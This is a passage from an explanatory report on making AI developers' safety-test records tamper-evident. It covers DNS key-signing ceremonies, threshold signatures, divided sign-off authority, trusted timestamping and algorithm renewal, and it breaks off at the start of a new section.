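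CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign prepares a file a month or two before each ceremony with the public keys for the next quarter. The rest follows IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) and the more detailed IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022):

1. Staff fetch the HSM from one safe and the smartcards that activate it from another. Different people know the two combinations, and nobody may be in the room alone.
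2. Crypto officers, who are volunteers from the internet community with no ties to ICANN or Verisign, unlock the deposit boxes that contain the cards. Each box needs the officer's key and a staff key.
3. Three of the seven officers for that site put their cards into the HSM, one at a time. Enough of them must stay for as long as it is active.
4. Staff load Verisign's file. Either a Verisign representative known to the participants reads out its hash, or the signing software confirms that the file follows from the previous one.
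5. The HSM signs, staff copy the result to a portable drive, and they switch the HSM off.

Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the policy. The protection comes from the cards, the sealed bags used to transport them and the people watching. When staff create a new key at the ceremony, they announce its hash to the witnesses, who can later check it against the published key.

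IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) lists the records of the ceremony on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia, which signed Verisign's keys for the first quarter of 2027. Anyone can download the annotated script, footage from three cameras and the HSM's audit log. There are also four signing logs, because ICANN was replacing the root key: one for going ahead with the next step, one for staying at the present step and two for backing out. The operator of the root therefore prepares several signed versions and chooses between them later, as a dishonest developer might do in May, but this is harmless because the logs are public.

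An AI developer can't gather volunteers every time its log needs a checkpoint, but it could hold one ceremony before the first entry. An auditor would watch staff take a new HSM out of its sealed packaging, create the key with export and backups switched off, and install the software that rejects inconsistent checkpoints. The auditor would take away the attestation and the public key's hash, and the HSM could then sign every hour without her. She would still have to trust the manufacturer, because she couldn't see inside the device.

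The automatic check in the root's signing software is the closest thing in the ceremony to a rule enforced by the device, but staff can override it. If the software can't trace a file to the previous one, they have to confirm the file with Verisign by another route, such as a phone call, and may then proceed. The override is sensible for the DNS, where a missed signature would disrupt much of the internet. A safety log can wait for a signature, so its rule doesn't need an override.

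If backups are switched off, the key is lost when the device fails. A developer could then falsely announce that its HSM has failed and start again with a new key and a cleaned-up history. The replacement of the DNS root key shows how to make this harder. According to ICANN, the move to new HSMs required a new root key, which first appeared in the root in January 2025. Computers that update automatically accept a new key only after seeing it there for 30 days, and IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* specifies that the current key has to sign it during that time. ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026, and *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, gives 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old one. A developer could likewise announce each new log key weeks ahead, signed with the old key. After a genuine failure, though,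 the old key can't sign anything, and only someone with an old checkpoint can tell whether the history is intact.

The outside crypto officers for the DNS root can't veto a signature. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers the case in which signatures are about to expire and the officers can't attend. If the physical keys to the deposit boxes holding the smartcards aren't available, staff film the event, write attestations and drill the boxes open. ICANN can always get at the HSM and the cards because they are in its building, but the officers and cameras make it hard to do so in secret. The same would be true of an HSM in a developer's server room if its smartcards were in a safe down the hall. An auditor who wanted to prevent a signature, rather than learn of it later, would have to keep the cards where the developer couldn't get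 them.

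## Dividing signing authority among staff, executives and the board

A company can apply the three-of-seven rule from the DNS root ceremony to its own people, so that no manager can approve a false safety record alone. Banks and accounting departments have long divided authority in this way. *Separation of duties* assigns the steps of a task to different people, so that whoever runs a safety test does not also decide whether the result permits a release. *Dual control* requires two people to act together to complete one step, as when a vault has two locks and no employee holds both keys.

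AI developers already use dual control to protect their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists "multi-party approval" among the protections for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but does not extend it to safety test records.

### How a t-of-n scheme works

In a *t-of-n* scheme, any *t* people out of a named group of *n* can sign. The simplest version uses *multiple signatures*. For example, five managers each have their own signing key, and a reader accepts a record only if it carries valid signatures from at least three of them. Because the reader enforces the rule, she needs a reliable list of the five public keys. If the developer can give her a new list along with the log, it can substitute its own keys. The list should therefore be in the log's first entry, covered by a checkpoint that an outsider holds.

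A *threshold signature* uses one signing key, which the managers hold in shares. The method builds on Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Two points fix a straight line and three points fix a parabola, so a dealer can hide a secret as a parabola's height at zero and give each person one other point on the curve. Suppose the secret is 6 and any three of five people should be able to recover it. The dealer picks two random numbers, here 2 and 1, and computes

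f(x) = 6 + 2x + x², keeping only the remainder after division by 17.

Persons 1 to 5 receive 9, 14, 4, 13 and 7. If persons 1, 2 and 3 meet, they compute

3 × 9 − 3 × 14 + 4 = −11, and −11 + 17 = 6.

The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which three people take part. Two people learn nothing about the secret by combining their shares, because every possible secret from 0 to 16 fits exactly one curve through their two points. Real schemes replace 17 with a prime number more than 70 digits long.

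Used by itself, Shamir's method has a weakness for signing, which is that the computer that combines the shares ends up with the whole key. *FROST*, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, also known as RFC 9591, avoids this. It produces a Schnorr signature, a common type whose main part is

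z = k + c × s

where s is the signing key, k is a random number for one use only, and c is a hash that covers the message. In the example, s equals 3s₁ − 3s₂ + s₃, where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three shares. If each person also contributes a part of k, the sum splits into pieces that each can compute alone:

z = (k₁ + 3c × s₁) + (k₂ − 3c × s₂) + (k₃ + c × s₃)

Signing takes two rounds. In the first, each signer picks two fresh random numbers and sends out public values derived from them. In the second, each signer uses the message and everyone's public values to compute a partial signature, and a coordinator adds the partial signatures together. Each signer mixes their two random numbers in a proportion that depends on the message and the full list of public values, which stops an attacker from forging a signature by combining pieces from many simultaneous signings.

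Nobody sees the whole key during signing, but an employee who generated it and handed out the shares could have kept a copy. The signers can prevent this by generating their shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists in one place.

In a *t*-of-*n* scheme, any *t* people can collude to sign whatever they like, and nobody can sign if more than *n* − *t* shares are lost. A 3-of-5 scheme still works after two shares are lost, but three colluders can defeat it. Raising *t* to four makes collusion harder but leaves room for only one lost share.

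The two versions also leave different evidence of who signed. *FROST Threshold Signatures*, an interactive explainer, notes that the finished signature is indistinguishable from an ordinary Schnorr signature. This simplifies verification, but a regulator can't tell which three of the five managers signed, and each can deny having done so. Separate signatures show who signed and add about 64 bytes each, so they seem better for decisions that somebody should answer for. A threshold signature suits the log's hourly checkpoints, where it matters little who took part and an intruder would have to break into three machines.

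### Who signs what

A signature is most useful when the signer vouches for something she knows first-hand. For a release decision, the division might look like this:

| Signer | Record | What the signer vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Test result | She ran this test on this version of the model and got this output |
| Safety lead | Interpretation | The result is over or under the threshold, for the stated reasons |
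| Executive | Deployment decision | She has seen both records and approves or refuses the release |
| Board or its safety committee | Receipt | It received the three records, whether or not it agrees with them |

Each person should sign a hash that covers the records before their own. The executive then can't claim that she saw a different result, and the board can't claim that nobody told it. Altering a record afterward also becomes harder, because its signer and everyone who signed after them would have to sign again, even if their own text stayed the same.

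Dividing signing authority works only if the company's computer administrators cannot sign in other people's names. If administrators can reset signers' keys as easily as passwords, one of them can sign as all four signers. Each signer needs a key on a personal hardware device, and the log should record every key change.

An AI model's approval should not count as an extra signature. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, the company's own model. Such a review may find errors, but the developer controls the model and can rerun it until it gives a favourable answer.

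### Three signers with one boss

Suppose a developer requires any three of five people to sign a release record. The five are the head of evaluations, the safety lead, the head of research and two outside directors from the board's safety committee. The first three report to the chief executive. If all three obey her, she can get a false record signed without either director, so the three signatures may represent only her decision.

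The directors can't block the record either, because three signatures are enough without them. Changing the rule helps more than adding signers from the same part of the company:

| Rule | Can the three staff sign without a director? | Can the two directors block a record together? | Pairs of absences that stop signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5 | Yes | No | None |
| Any 4 of 5 | No | Yes | All 10 possible pairs |
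| 2 of the 3 staff and 1 of the 2 directors | No | Yes | 4 of the 10 |

The last rule gives the same protection as requiring four of five signatures, with fewer stoppages. If signers sign separately, a reader can easily check that the rule was followed. A single threshold signature can't show this because ordinary key shares are interchangeable, so the company would need one threshold key for the staff and another for the directors. Even then, the directors count as a second party only if the chief executive can't replace them. A company controlled by its founder may still have only one independent party.

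Reporting lines also change after a company has chosen its signers. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter commentary by aidatumpoint, describes a 2026 reorganisation in which OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one vice president, who reports to the chief research officer. A scheme that counted the heads of safety and research as two independent signers would then have had only one independent signer, even though no keys had changed.

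### Sarbanes-Oxley and the personal signature

US accounting has the best-tested example of executives signing personally for their company's records. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. Under section 302, they certify that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's controls and any fraud by people with a significant role in those controls. Section 906 makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it does not meet the Act's requirements, with up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the false certification is wilful.

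Researchers first tested whether the signatures changed anything by looking at share prices around the August 2002 deadline for several hundred large companies to certify their accounts under a separate SEC order. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no reaction. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that banks' shares rose, perhaps because outsiders find a bank's accounts especially hard to judge. These studies measure what investors learned from the signatures, not whether executives became more honest.

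*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies' manipulation of profits through accounting estimates, such as assuming that more customers will pay their bills, grew until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and fell after it. Manipulation through real decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, rose after the Act. The Act made executives personally certify financial reports, though its other provisions may explain some of the change. But if executives respond to personal liability by switching to manipulation that their signature doesn't cover, a safety executive who must sign for test results might try to influence which tests staff run.

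A signature also doesn't prove what the signer knew. HealthSouth, a US hospital company, had overstated its profits by billions of dollars when its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, and its chief financial officer, Weston Smith, certified its accounts in August 2002. Smith went to prosecutors the following March and pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, although a judge in a civil case later held him liable for almost $2.9 billion. His signature would have been harder to explain away if it had covered the underlying records, as in the chain of four signatures above, and not just the finished report.

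### What AI developers publish about sign-off

The published policies of AI developers mostly describe who advises and who decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. This division is close to the one in the table, but it doesn't include signatures.

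Under the later governance framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. If an incident later brings about one of those conditions, the document will show whether the company foresaw it, so the company would have an obvious reason to rewrite the document.

Anthropic's arrangements changed between 2025 and 2026. Its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and a process for anonymous reports from staff. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewritten policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision to proceed if it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. The trust can choose directors and its members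 have no financial stake in the company, so it is probably the most independent internal signer that either company describes.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) plans central logs of all critical development work, which AI will search for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also recommends that the whole industry eventually restrict even a chief executive's ability to bypass the rules on internal use of models. This recommendation covers the use of models, not record-keeping, and Anthropic says it can't commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

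Somebody also has to check that the sign-offs happened. In most large companies this is a job for *internal audit*, a team of employees or contractors who examine the company's controls and report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking AI developers' governance as a whole, rather than testing particular models. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should assign responsibility for this kind of check, but they can choose who does it.

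An internal auditor could compare each release with the log and ask for any missing signature. She shouldn't be one of the signers, because she would then be auditing her own decision. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit might not catch a missing signature until three more models had come out. Gomez and colleagues suggest unscheduled reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, for events such as a deployment without the required safety sign-off.

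Gomez and colleagues use the 2017 data breach at Equifax, a US credit bureau, to show that formal oversight can have little effect in practice. The company had risk registers and incident policies, but staff had not fixed known security flaws. Similarly, a complete set of signatures on a safety log would not prove that anyone had read the test results.

### Recording a refusal

If the log holds only completed approvals, it won't show that anyone objected. Suppose the safety lead refuses to sign the April release and the company finds three other signers. A 3-of-5 threshold signature would look the same as if she had been away. Separate signatures would show that hers is missing, but not why.

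To record dissent, the company needs to add a log entry when it asks for signatures, naming the five people and a deadline. Each then signs either an approval or a refusal with reasons, and the log marks anyone who did neither. The company also needs to add an entry if it withdraws the request or replaces a signer. An outsider should hold a checkpoint that covers any refusal before the release goes ahead, so that the company can't delete the objection later.

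OpenAI has moved some way towards dividing signing authority. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should require structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the most advanced models. 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the steps. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The argument then goes to the head or vice president of research, the safety lead and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The board's committee has access to the documents.

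Assigning a dissenter is a good idea because an employee whose job is to object takes less risk by objecting. A false approval needs all three signers to go along with it, so one refusal is enough to stop it, but the signers may not feel free to refuse.

In October 2026, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, including a former co-leader of its safety case programme, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side, and the disputes it describes concern contacts with outsiders and access to an executive's email, not a refusal to sign. But staff who are unsure what might get them dismissed are unlikely to put a signed objection in a permanent log. Anonymous reports are safer for the employee,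 but a reader can't tell whether one came from the safety lead or from somebody who knew nothing about the test.

### A company that acts together

When signing authority is divided, no engineer, administrator or executive can produce a valid record alone. A false record then requires several people to lie, and any of them might refuse or talk to a prosecutor, as Smith did. That risk deters fraud, but the required number of signers can still be too small to prevent collusion. Fifteen former HealthSouth employees pleaded guilty in a fraud that lasted for years, including all five people who had served as chief financial officer. The New York accountants who changed their computers' clocks also acted together.

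A developer's management can also dismiss signers who object, rather than persuade them, and have replacements sign a new history from the first entry. Unless somebody has kept an old checkpoint, the dismissed signers will have only their testimony to counter a complete set of valid signatures.

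## How trusted timestamping works

A developer that replaces its signers can have the new ones sign a new history, but it can't get an outsider to backdate that history unless the outsider agrees to lie. The outsider is usually a timestamping authority (TSA), which signs a hash together with the current time and returns the result as a *timestamp token*. Most TSAs use the format that Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, better known as RFC 3161.

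### From request to token

Suppose the developer wants to date its March evaluation result on the day staff log it.

1. The developer's software joins the record to its salt and computes the SHA-256 hash.
2. It sends the TSA the hash, the name of the hash function and a *nonce*, a large random number that it will use only once.
3. The TSA checks that it recognises the hash function and that the hash has the right length, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256. It should refuse a hash function that it knows to be weak, though each TSA decides for itself which ones are.
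4. The TSA reads its clock and signs the hash, the time, the nonce and a few other fields, using a key that it uses for nothing else.
5. The developer's software checks the signature and confirms that the token contains the hash and nonce it sent. Without the nonce, somebody on the network between them could reply with an old token for the same hash.
6. Years later, a regulator receives the record, the salt and the token. She recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the token and checks the TSA's signature.

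For the last check she needs the TSA's *certificate*, a statement in which another company, a certification authority, confirms that a public key belongs to this TSA until a given date. She also has to check that the authority hasn't *revoked* the certificate (cancelled it early).

The main fields in a token are these:

| Field | What it contains | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Message imprint | The hash and the name of the hash function | Which file the token belongs to |
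| Serial number | A number that the TSA never uses twice | Which token to look for in the TSA's archive |
| Generation time | The date and time in UTC, at least to the second | When the TSA made the token |
| Accuracy | The largest error the TSA expects in that time | The earliest and latest possible moments |
| Ordering | True or false | Whether the times alone always put this TSA's tokens in order |
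| Policy | A code for the rules the TSA follows | How the TSA looks after its clock and key |

If the generation time is 14:03:10 and the accuracy is one second, the TSA made the token between 14:03:09 and 14:03:11. Suppose the developer timestamps the test result at 14:03:10 and the release approval at 14:03:11, each to within a second. Adams and colleagues allow a verifier to order two such tokens only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies, here two seconds. These tokens therefore don't show that the result came before the approval, unless the same TSA issued both with the ordering field set to true. If both records are in one hash-chained log, the chain shows their order anyway.

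### What the authority doesn't check

The TSA must not examine the hash beyond checking its length. This keeps the record confidential, but it also means the TSA will stamp a false result, or a random number, as readily as a true result. The developer could get tokens for both an "over" and a "not over" version of the result on the same afternoon in March, and neither token would show that the other existed.

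The TSA must also leave the requester's name out of the token, even if it knows who the requester is. A verifier therefore can't tell from the token whether the developer, an employee or a journalist with a leaked copy asked for the stamp. If the developer wants to tie the token to itself, it can sign the record first and have the TSA stamp the signature. The token then shows that the signature existed by the time in the token. This also limits the developer's ability to blame a stolen signing key, since a thief who took the key in June can't have produced a signature stamped in March.

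RFC 3161 doesn't require the TSA to be an outsider. It mentions that an organisation might run one for internal use, and free software makes this easy. An internal TSA can expose one employee who backdates a file. But a company that controls both the clock and the key can issue itself a valid token for any date, so outsiders still have to rely mostly on the company's honesty. The regulator should look at the name on the TSA's certificate and find out who owns that service. As a middle option, an outside TSA can install its equipment on the customer's premises and manage it remotely. That reduces the need to trust the customer only if the customer's staff can't reach the key or change the clock.

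### One token for thousands of records

A developer can put its records' hashes in a Merkle tree and have the TSA stamp only the root, so it doesn't need a token for each record. With 5,000 records, linking any one of them to the root takes 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007; RFC 4998) standardised this way of storing timestamps. The developer can delete a record, for example to comply with a privacy law, without weakening the evidence for the rest.

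A log's checkpoint already contains the root, so one token per hourly checkpoint, or 8,760 a year, covers the whole log. All records added since the previous checkpoint get the same time. If staff log a result at 9:05 and the TSA stamps the checkpoint at 10:00, the token is evidence only that the result existed by 10:00.

### Rules for the clock and the key

The policy field matters because two tokens can look alike even when one TSA is much more careful than the other. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets out a widely copied baseline that is technically equivalent to a European standard of the time. The TSA's clock must be accurate to a second or better and traceable to a recognised time laboratory, and the TSA must stop issuing tokens if the clock drifts outside that limit. At least two trusted employees must take part in creating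 the signing key, inside tamper-resistant hardware. Staff in trusted roles must have no conflicts of interest. A TSA that closes must hand its records to a reliable party and destroy its keys, and every TSA must arrange in advance to cover the cost of this in case it goes bankrupt.

A TSA can claim to follow these rules without an outside assessment, as long as it shows its evidence to customers who ask. The baseline does not cover liability, and Pinkas and colleagues point out that a TSA may disclaim it unless the law provides otherwise.

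Some services have loosened the rules. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, adapted the same text for its own TSA. Its version lets the TSA keep its key with a cloud provider, and omits both the section on recording key and clock events and the rule on conflicts of interest. These choices may suit software releases, where mistakes are usually found quickly. The missing records would matter more for a safety log that a court may examine in ten years.

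The European Union supervises providers of its strictest class of timestamps, called *qualified* timestamps. Under the eIDAS regulation of 2014, these providers must pass an outside audit before they start and at least every two years afterwards. Each member state publishes a list of its qualified providers, and a national supervisor can remove a provider that breaks the rules. If a violation causes damage, the law presumes that the provider was at fault unless it proves otherwise. A regulator who receives a qualified token can look up the provider on an official list instead of judging its security herself. Supervision can still miss serious weaknesses, as it did with DigiNotar, which was a registered provider of qualified certificates when the intruder broke in.

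### When a key is stolen or a certificate expires

A thief who copies a TSA's key can sign a token with any date. Adams and colleagues say that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including the genuine ones. They therefore recommend that the certification authority state its reason when it revokes a certificate. If the reason is harmless, for example because the TSA is closing down, tokens from before the revocation stay valid. If the authority gives no reason, verifiers must treat every token signed with that key as invalid, so a clerical omission could invalidate years of a developer's evidence.

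After a certificate expires, the certification authority usually stops reporting whether anyone has stolen the key. A verifier can still accept an old token if she knows that the key has remained safe and that the hash function and signature algorithm are still sound. But ten years later, she may have no way to find out whether the key has remained safe.

One defence is an archive of every token the TSA has issued. If a forged token turns up with a March date, its serial number will be missing from the archive or will belong to another token. Haber and Stornetta saw it as an advantage of signed timestamps that the service wouldn't need to store anything, but without stored records nobody can tell forged tokens from genuine ones. The archive has to be kept out of the thief's reach and preserved for a long time. Pinkas and colleagues mention keeping records for at least a year after the key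 expires, which is short for a dispute about an AI model's release. The developer or its auditor could ask the TSA for longer retention in the contract.

Getting tokens from two unrelated TSAs also protects against the theft of one TSA's key. The two should use different signature algorithms, because a mathematical advance against one algorithm would affect every TSA that uses it.

### Renewing old evidence

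Evidence that has to outlive its algorithms needs renewal before they fail. Gondrom and colleagues describe two kinds.

*Timestamp renewal* protects a timestamp whose signature is about to become unsafe. Suppose a TSA stamps a record in March 2027 using signature algorithm A, and in 2032 experts expect A to fail soon. The token's holder hashes it and gets a second token for that hash, signed with a stronger algorithm, B. If A is broken by 2045, a verifier can check the second token, which shows that the first existed in 2032. Nobody could forge A's signatures then, so the first token is genuine and the verifier can accept its date. From 2032 onwards, the holder only has to monitor the newest token.

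*Hash-tree renewal* is for a failing hash function. A new stamp on the old token wouldn't be enough, because the old token refers to the record only by its old hash. If somebody finds a second record with that hash, the tokens fit both. The new token has to cover the record itself:

new hash = H(H(record) ‖ H(all earlier tokens))

where H is the new hash function. Haber and Stornetta got this wrong in 1991 by suggesting that renewing the certificate alone was sufficient. They corrected it a year later with a co-author: Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, specify that the new stamp must cover the document and its certificate together.

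An auditor who holds only the tokens can carry out timestamp renewal without the developer's help. Hash-tree renewal requires the records themselves, so either the developer must cooperate or an outsider must have full copies. Bouncy Castle, a free cryptography library, includes functions for both, according to its documentation page *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*. But a developer that wants its old evidence to lapse can simply not renew it, so the developer shouldn't be the only party with a duty to renew.

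Gondrom and colleagues warn that a timestamp on encrypted data doesn't always prove what the readable version said, because someone may be able to choose a different key that decrypts the same data to something else. A developer who deposits encrypted records with an outsider can avoid this problem by having the TSA stamp a salted hash of the readable record.

### Dating without relying on one signer

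*Linked timestamping*, Haber and Stornetta's method of including details of the previous request in each certificate, gives stronger evidence of the order of documents than of their dates. The links place a document only between the requests before and after it, an interval that may be seconds on a busy service but could be a week on one with two customers. In Just's backdating attack, the service and a client attach a false stamp to an old one. The attack works against the clock time in a certificate, but Just notes that it fails when the verifier compares two documents by following the links from one to the other.

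Haber and Stornetta also proposed a method that needs no central service. The document's hash serves as the seed for a random-number generator, which picks *k* other users, and each of them signs the hash and the time. To fake a date, a cheat needs a hash that happens to pick only accomplices. If a fraction *ε* of users is dishonest, this takes on average

(1/ε)^k attempts,

or ten billion if one user in ten is dishonest and the generator picks ten. Haber and Stornetta thought that the cheat would also have trouble finding a plausible document for each attempt. Salting removes that obstacle, because the developer can keep the false record and change only the salt. Ten billion attempts is little work for a modern computer, so a safety log would need more signers. With thirty, the figure rises to 10³⁰. Witnesses give a log a similar kind of protection, and many of them also date what they sign.

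Another way is to publish the hash where nobody can withdraw it. Bayer and colleagues suggested combining many users' hashes in a tree and printing each day's root in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries would then keep on microfilm. To fake an old root, a forger would have to alter copies all over the world. Surety, the company that grew out of this research, began printing a hash in the *New York Times* every week in 1995. A printed hash dates a record only to the day or week of the edition, but customers can keep the more frequent roots that lead up to it. A mailing-list post by May (1994) quotes a plan for a service that would close its trees less than a minute apart.

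The printed root is useful only to someone who still has the hashes that connect it to the record. Haber and Stornetta say in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that their scheme's security depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining reliably available.

A public blockchain can publish hashes as a newspaper does, but continuously. It is a list of transactions, grouped into blocks, that thousands of computers copy and check, and anyone can pay to include a hash. On Bitcoin, a new block appears about every ten minutes. The computer that adds a block sets its time, which must be later than the median time of the previous 11 blocks. Other computers reject the block if its time is more than two hours ahead of their own clocks. A Bitcoin date can therefore be wrong by an hour or two, though the order of the blocks is much harder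 to change. Ethereum's dates are more precise because its 2022 redesign spaced blocks at fixed intervals of 12 seconds.

| Method | Precision of the date | What it takes to fake an old date |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 3161 token | About a second | The TSA's help, or its key |
| Linked timestamps | The gap between neighbouring requests | The service's help, and a challenger who doesn't follow the links far enough |
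| Newspaper | The day or week of the edition | Altering the surviving copies |
| Bitcoin | An hour or two | Redoing the computing work behind every later block |

A time-stamping authority (TSA) is accurate to within a second or two, which is more precision than most safety logs need. Publishing a hash in a newspaper has the advantage that readers don't have to trust a signer. A developer can easily combine the two by getting a TSA token every hour and publishing one hash each week that covers all of that week's tokens.

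### Algorithms that age

Timestamps may have to outlast the algorithms they rely on. Gondrom and colleagues note that some signed data has to stay in an archive for 30 years or more. The timestamping papers of 1991 and 1992 both cited MD4, a hash function by Ronald Rivest, as seeming reasonably secure. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin published a way to find two files with the same MD4 hash. RFC 3161 used MD5 and SHA-1 as its examples in 2001. Researchers produced different files with the same MD5 hash in 2004, and did the same for SHA-1 in 2017. A developer that can make such pairs could prepare an "over" record and a "not over" record with the same hash, get one timestamp token that is valid for both, and decide later which record to show.

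Signature algorithms are the more urgent worry at the end of 2026. Nearly all TSAs sign with RSA or elliptic curves, both of which a large quantum computer could break. On 2 December the US National Security Agency told the operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate the transition to post-quantum cryptography", which is designed to resist such computers. The announcement cites recent discoveries by AI companies. Tangermann (2026) quotes it in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, a headline that goes further than anything the agency disclosed. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic jointly said that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and said that the US post-quantum standards were unaffected.

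*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum algorithms by mid-2027 and will not publish their methods. They had planned to move several years later, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). The security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) adds that the companies haven't said which algorithms are affected, whether an attack needs a quantum computer, or exactly when they discovered the flaws.

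The missing dates are a problem for renewal, which only works if it happens before anyone can forge the old signature. A verifier in 2040 may find a token from October 2026 that was renewed in January 2027, and will want to know whether forgery was possible in between. Gondrom and colleagues warned in 2007 that an algorithm may turn out to have been unsafe before the public knew. They recommended keeping at least two sets of evidence from different TSAs, with different hash functions and signature algorithms.

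Timestamping also involves a conflict of interest here, because OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety logs a TSA might date, now hold unpublished attacks on widely used cryptography. Nothing they have published suggests that either can forge a TSA's signature. But until TSAs change algorithms, a reader who relies on a token to check either company's log has to assume that the company can't forge one. A checkpoint that an auditor already holds, or a hash in an old newspaper, doesn't require that assumption. Haber and Stornetta noted in 1991 that linked timestamps don't depend on signatures for their order either. Bitcoin's block order depends on hashing, whereas Ethereum's depends on elliptic-curve signatures.

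It is sensible for a developer to renew its existing tokens now, with a TSA that signs with a post-quantum algorithm, and to keep watching for new attacks, because the newer algorithms have had less testing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one of the company's models found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) says that HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and that the attack cut the work of breaking its smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards process.

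ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, is in a better position. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports on a new quantum attack that Anthropic's model found against it and a related encryption standard. The attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. A developer that wants a second line of defence can add a token from a TSA that uses SLH-DSA, whose security rests only on hash functions. Its signatures are large, at 7,856 bytes or more, but an hourly token would add only about 69 megabytes of them a year.

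## What a trusted timestamp proves and what it does not

However well a timestamping authority (TSA) guards its key and renews its algorithms, a valid token supports only one conclusion, which is that data with this hash existed no later than this time. The developer's staff may have written the data a minute earlier or ten years earlier, and what they wrote may be false. Even this one conclusion depends on four premises:

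1. Only the TSA could sign with its key, and nobody could forge its signatures before someone renewed the token.
2. The TSA's clock was right to within the stated accuracy, and its staff didn't enter a false time.
3. Nobody can find two files with the same hash, or write a file to fit a hash chosen earlier. Otherwise the developer could stamp a hash in March and write the matching record in June.
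4. The reader has the exact file that the developer stamped, and its salt.

Tokens are useful because what they prove does not depend on the developer's honesty. A regulator who accepts all four premises can ignore whatever the developer says about the date. But a dishonest developer can still mislead her with valid tokens, because they prove so little.

### Two tokens 1.5 seconds apart

Suppose the developer wants to show that it had the test result before it approved the release. The time on the approval's token is 1.5 seconds after the time on the result's, and each is accurate to within one second. The TSA may have made the result's token up to a second after the time it shows, and the approval's up to a second before, so the approval's token may have come first by up to half a second.

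This is why Adams and colleagues require the gap to exceed the sum of the two accuracies, here two seconds. A TSA accurate to 0.5 seconds would establish the order of the tokens, since the accuracies would then add up to one second. A TSA that sets the ordering field to true would also establish the order, but only among its own tokens.

Even when the order of the tokens is certain, it shows only the order in which the records were stamped. A manager could approve the release in the morning, receive the result in the afternoon, and have the result stamped before the approval. If the approval record contains the result's token, the record must have been finished after the TSA issued that token, because nobody can predict a TSA's signature, though the manager may still have made the decision that morning.

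### Stamping both answers

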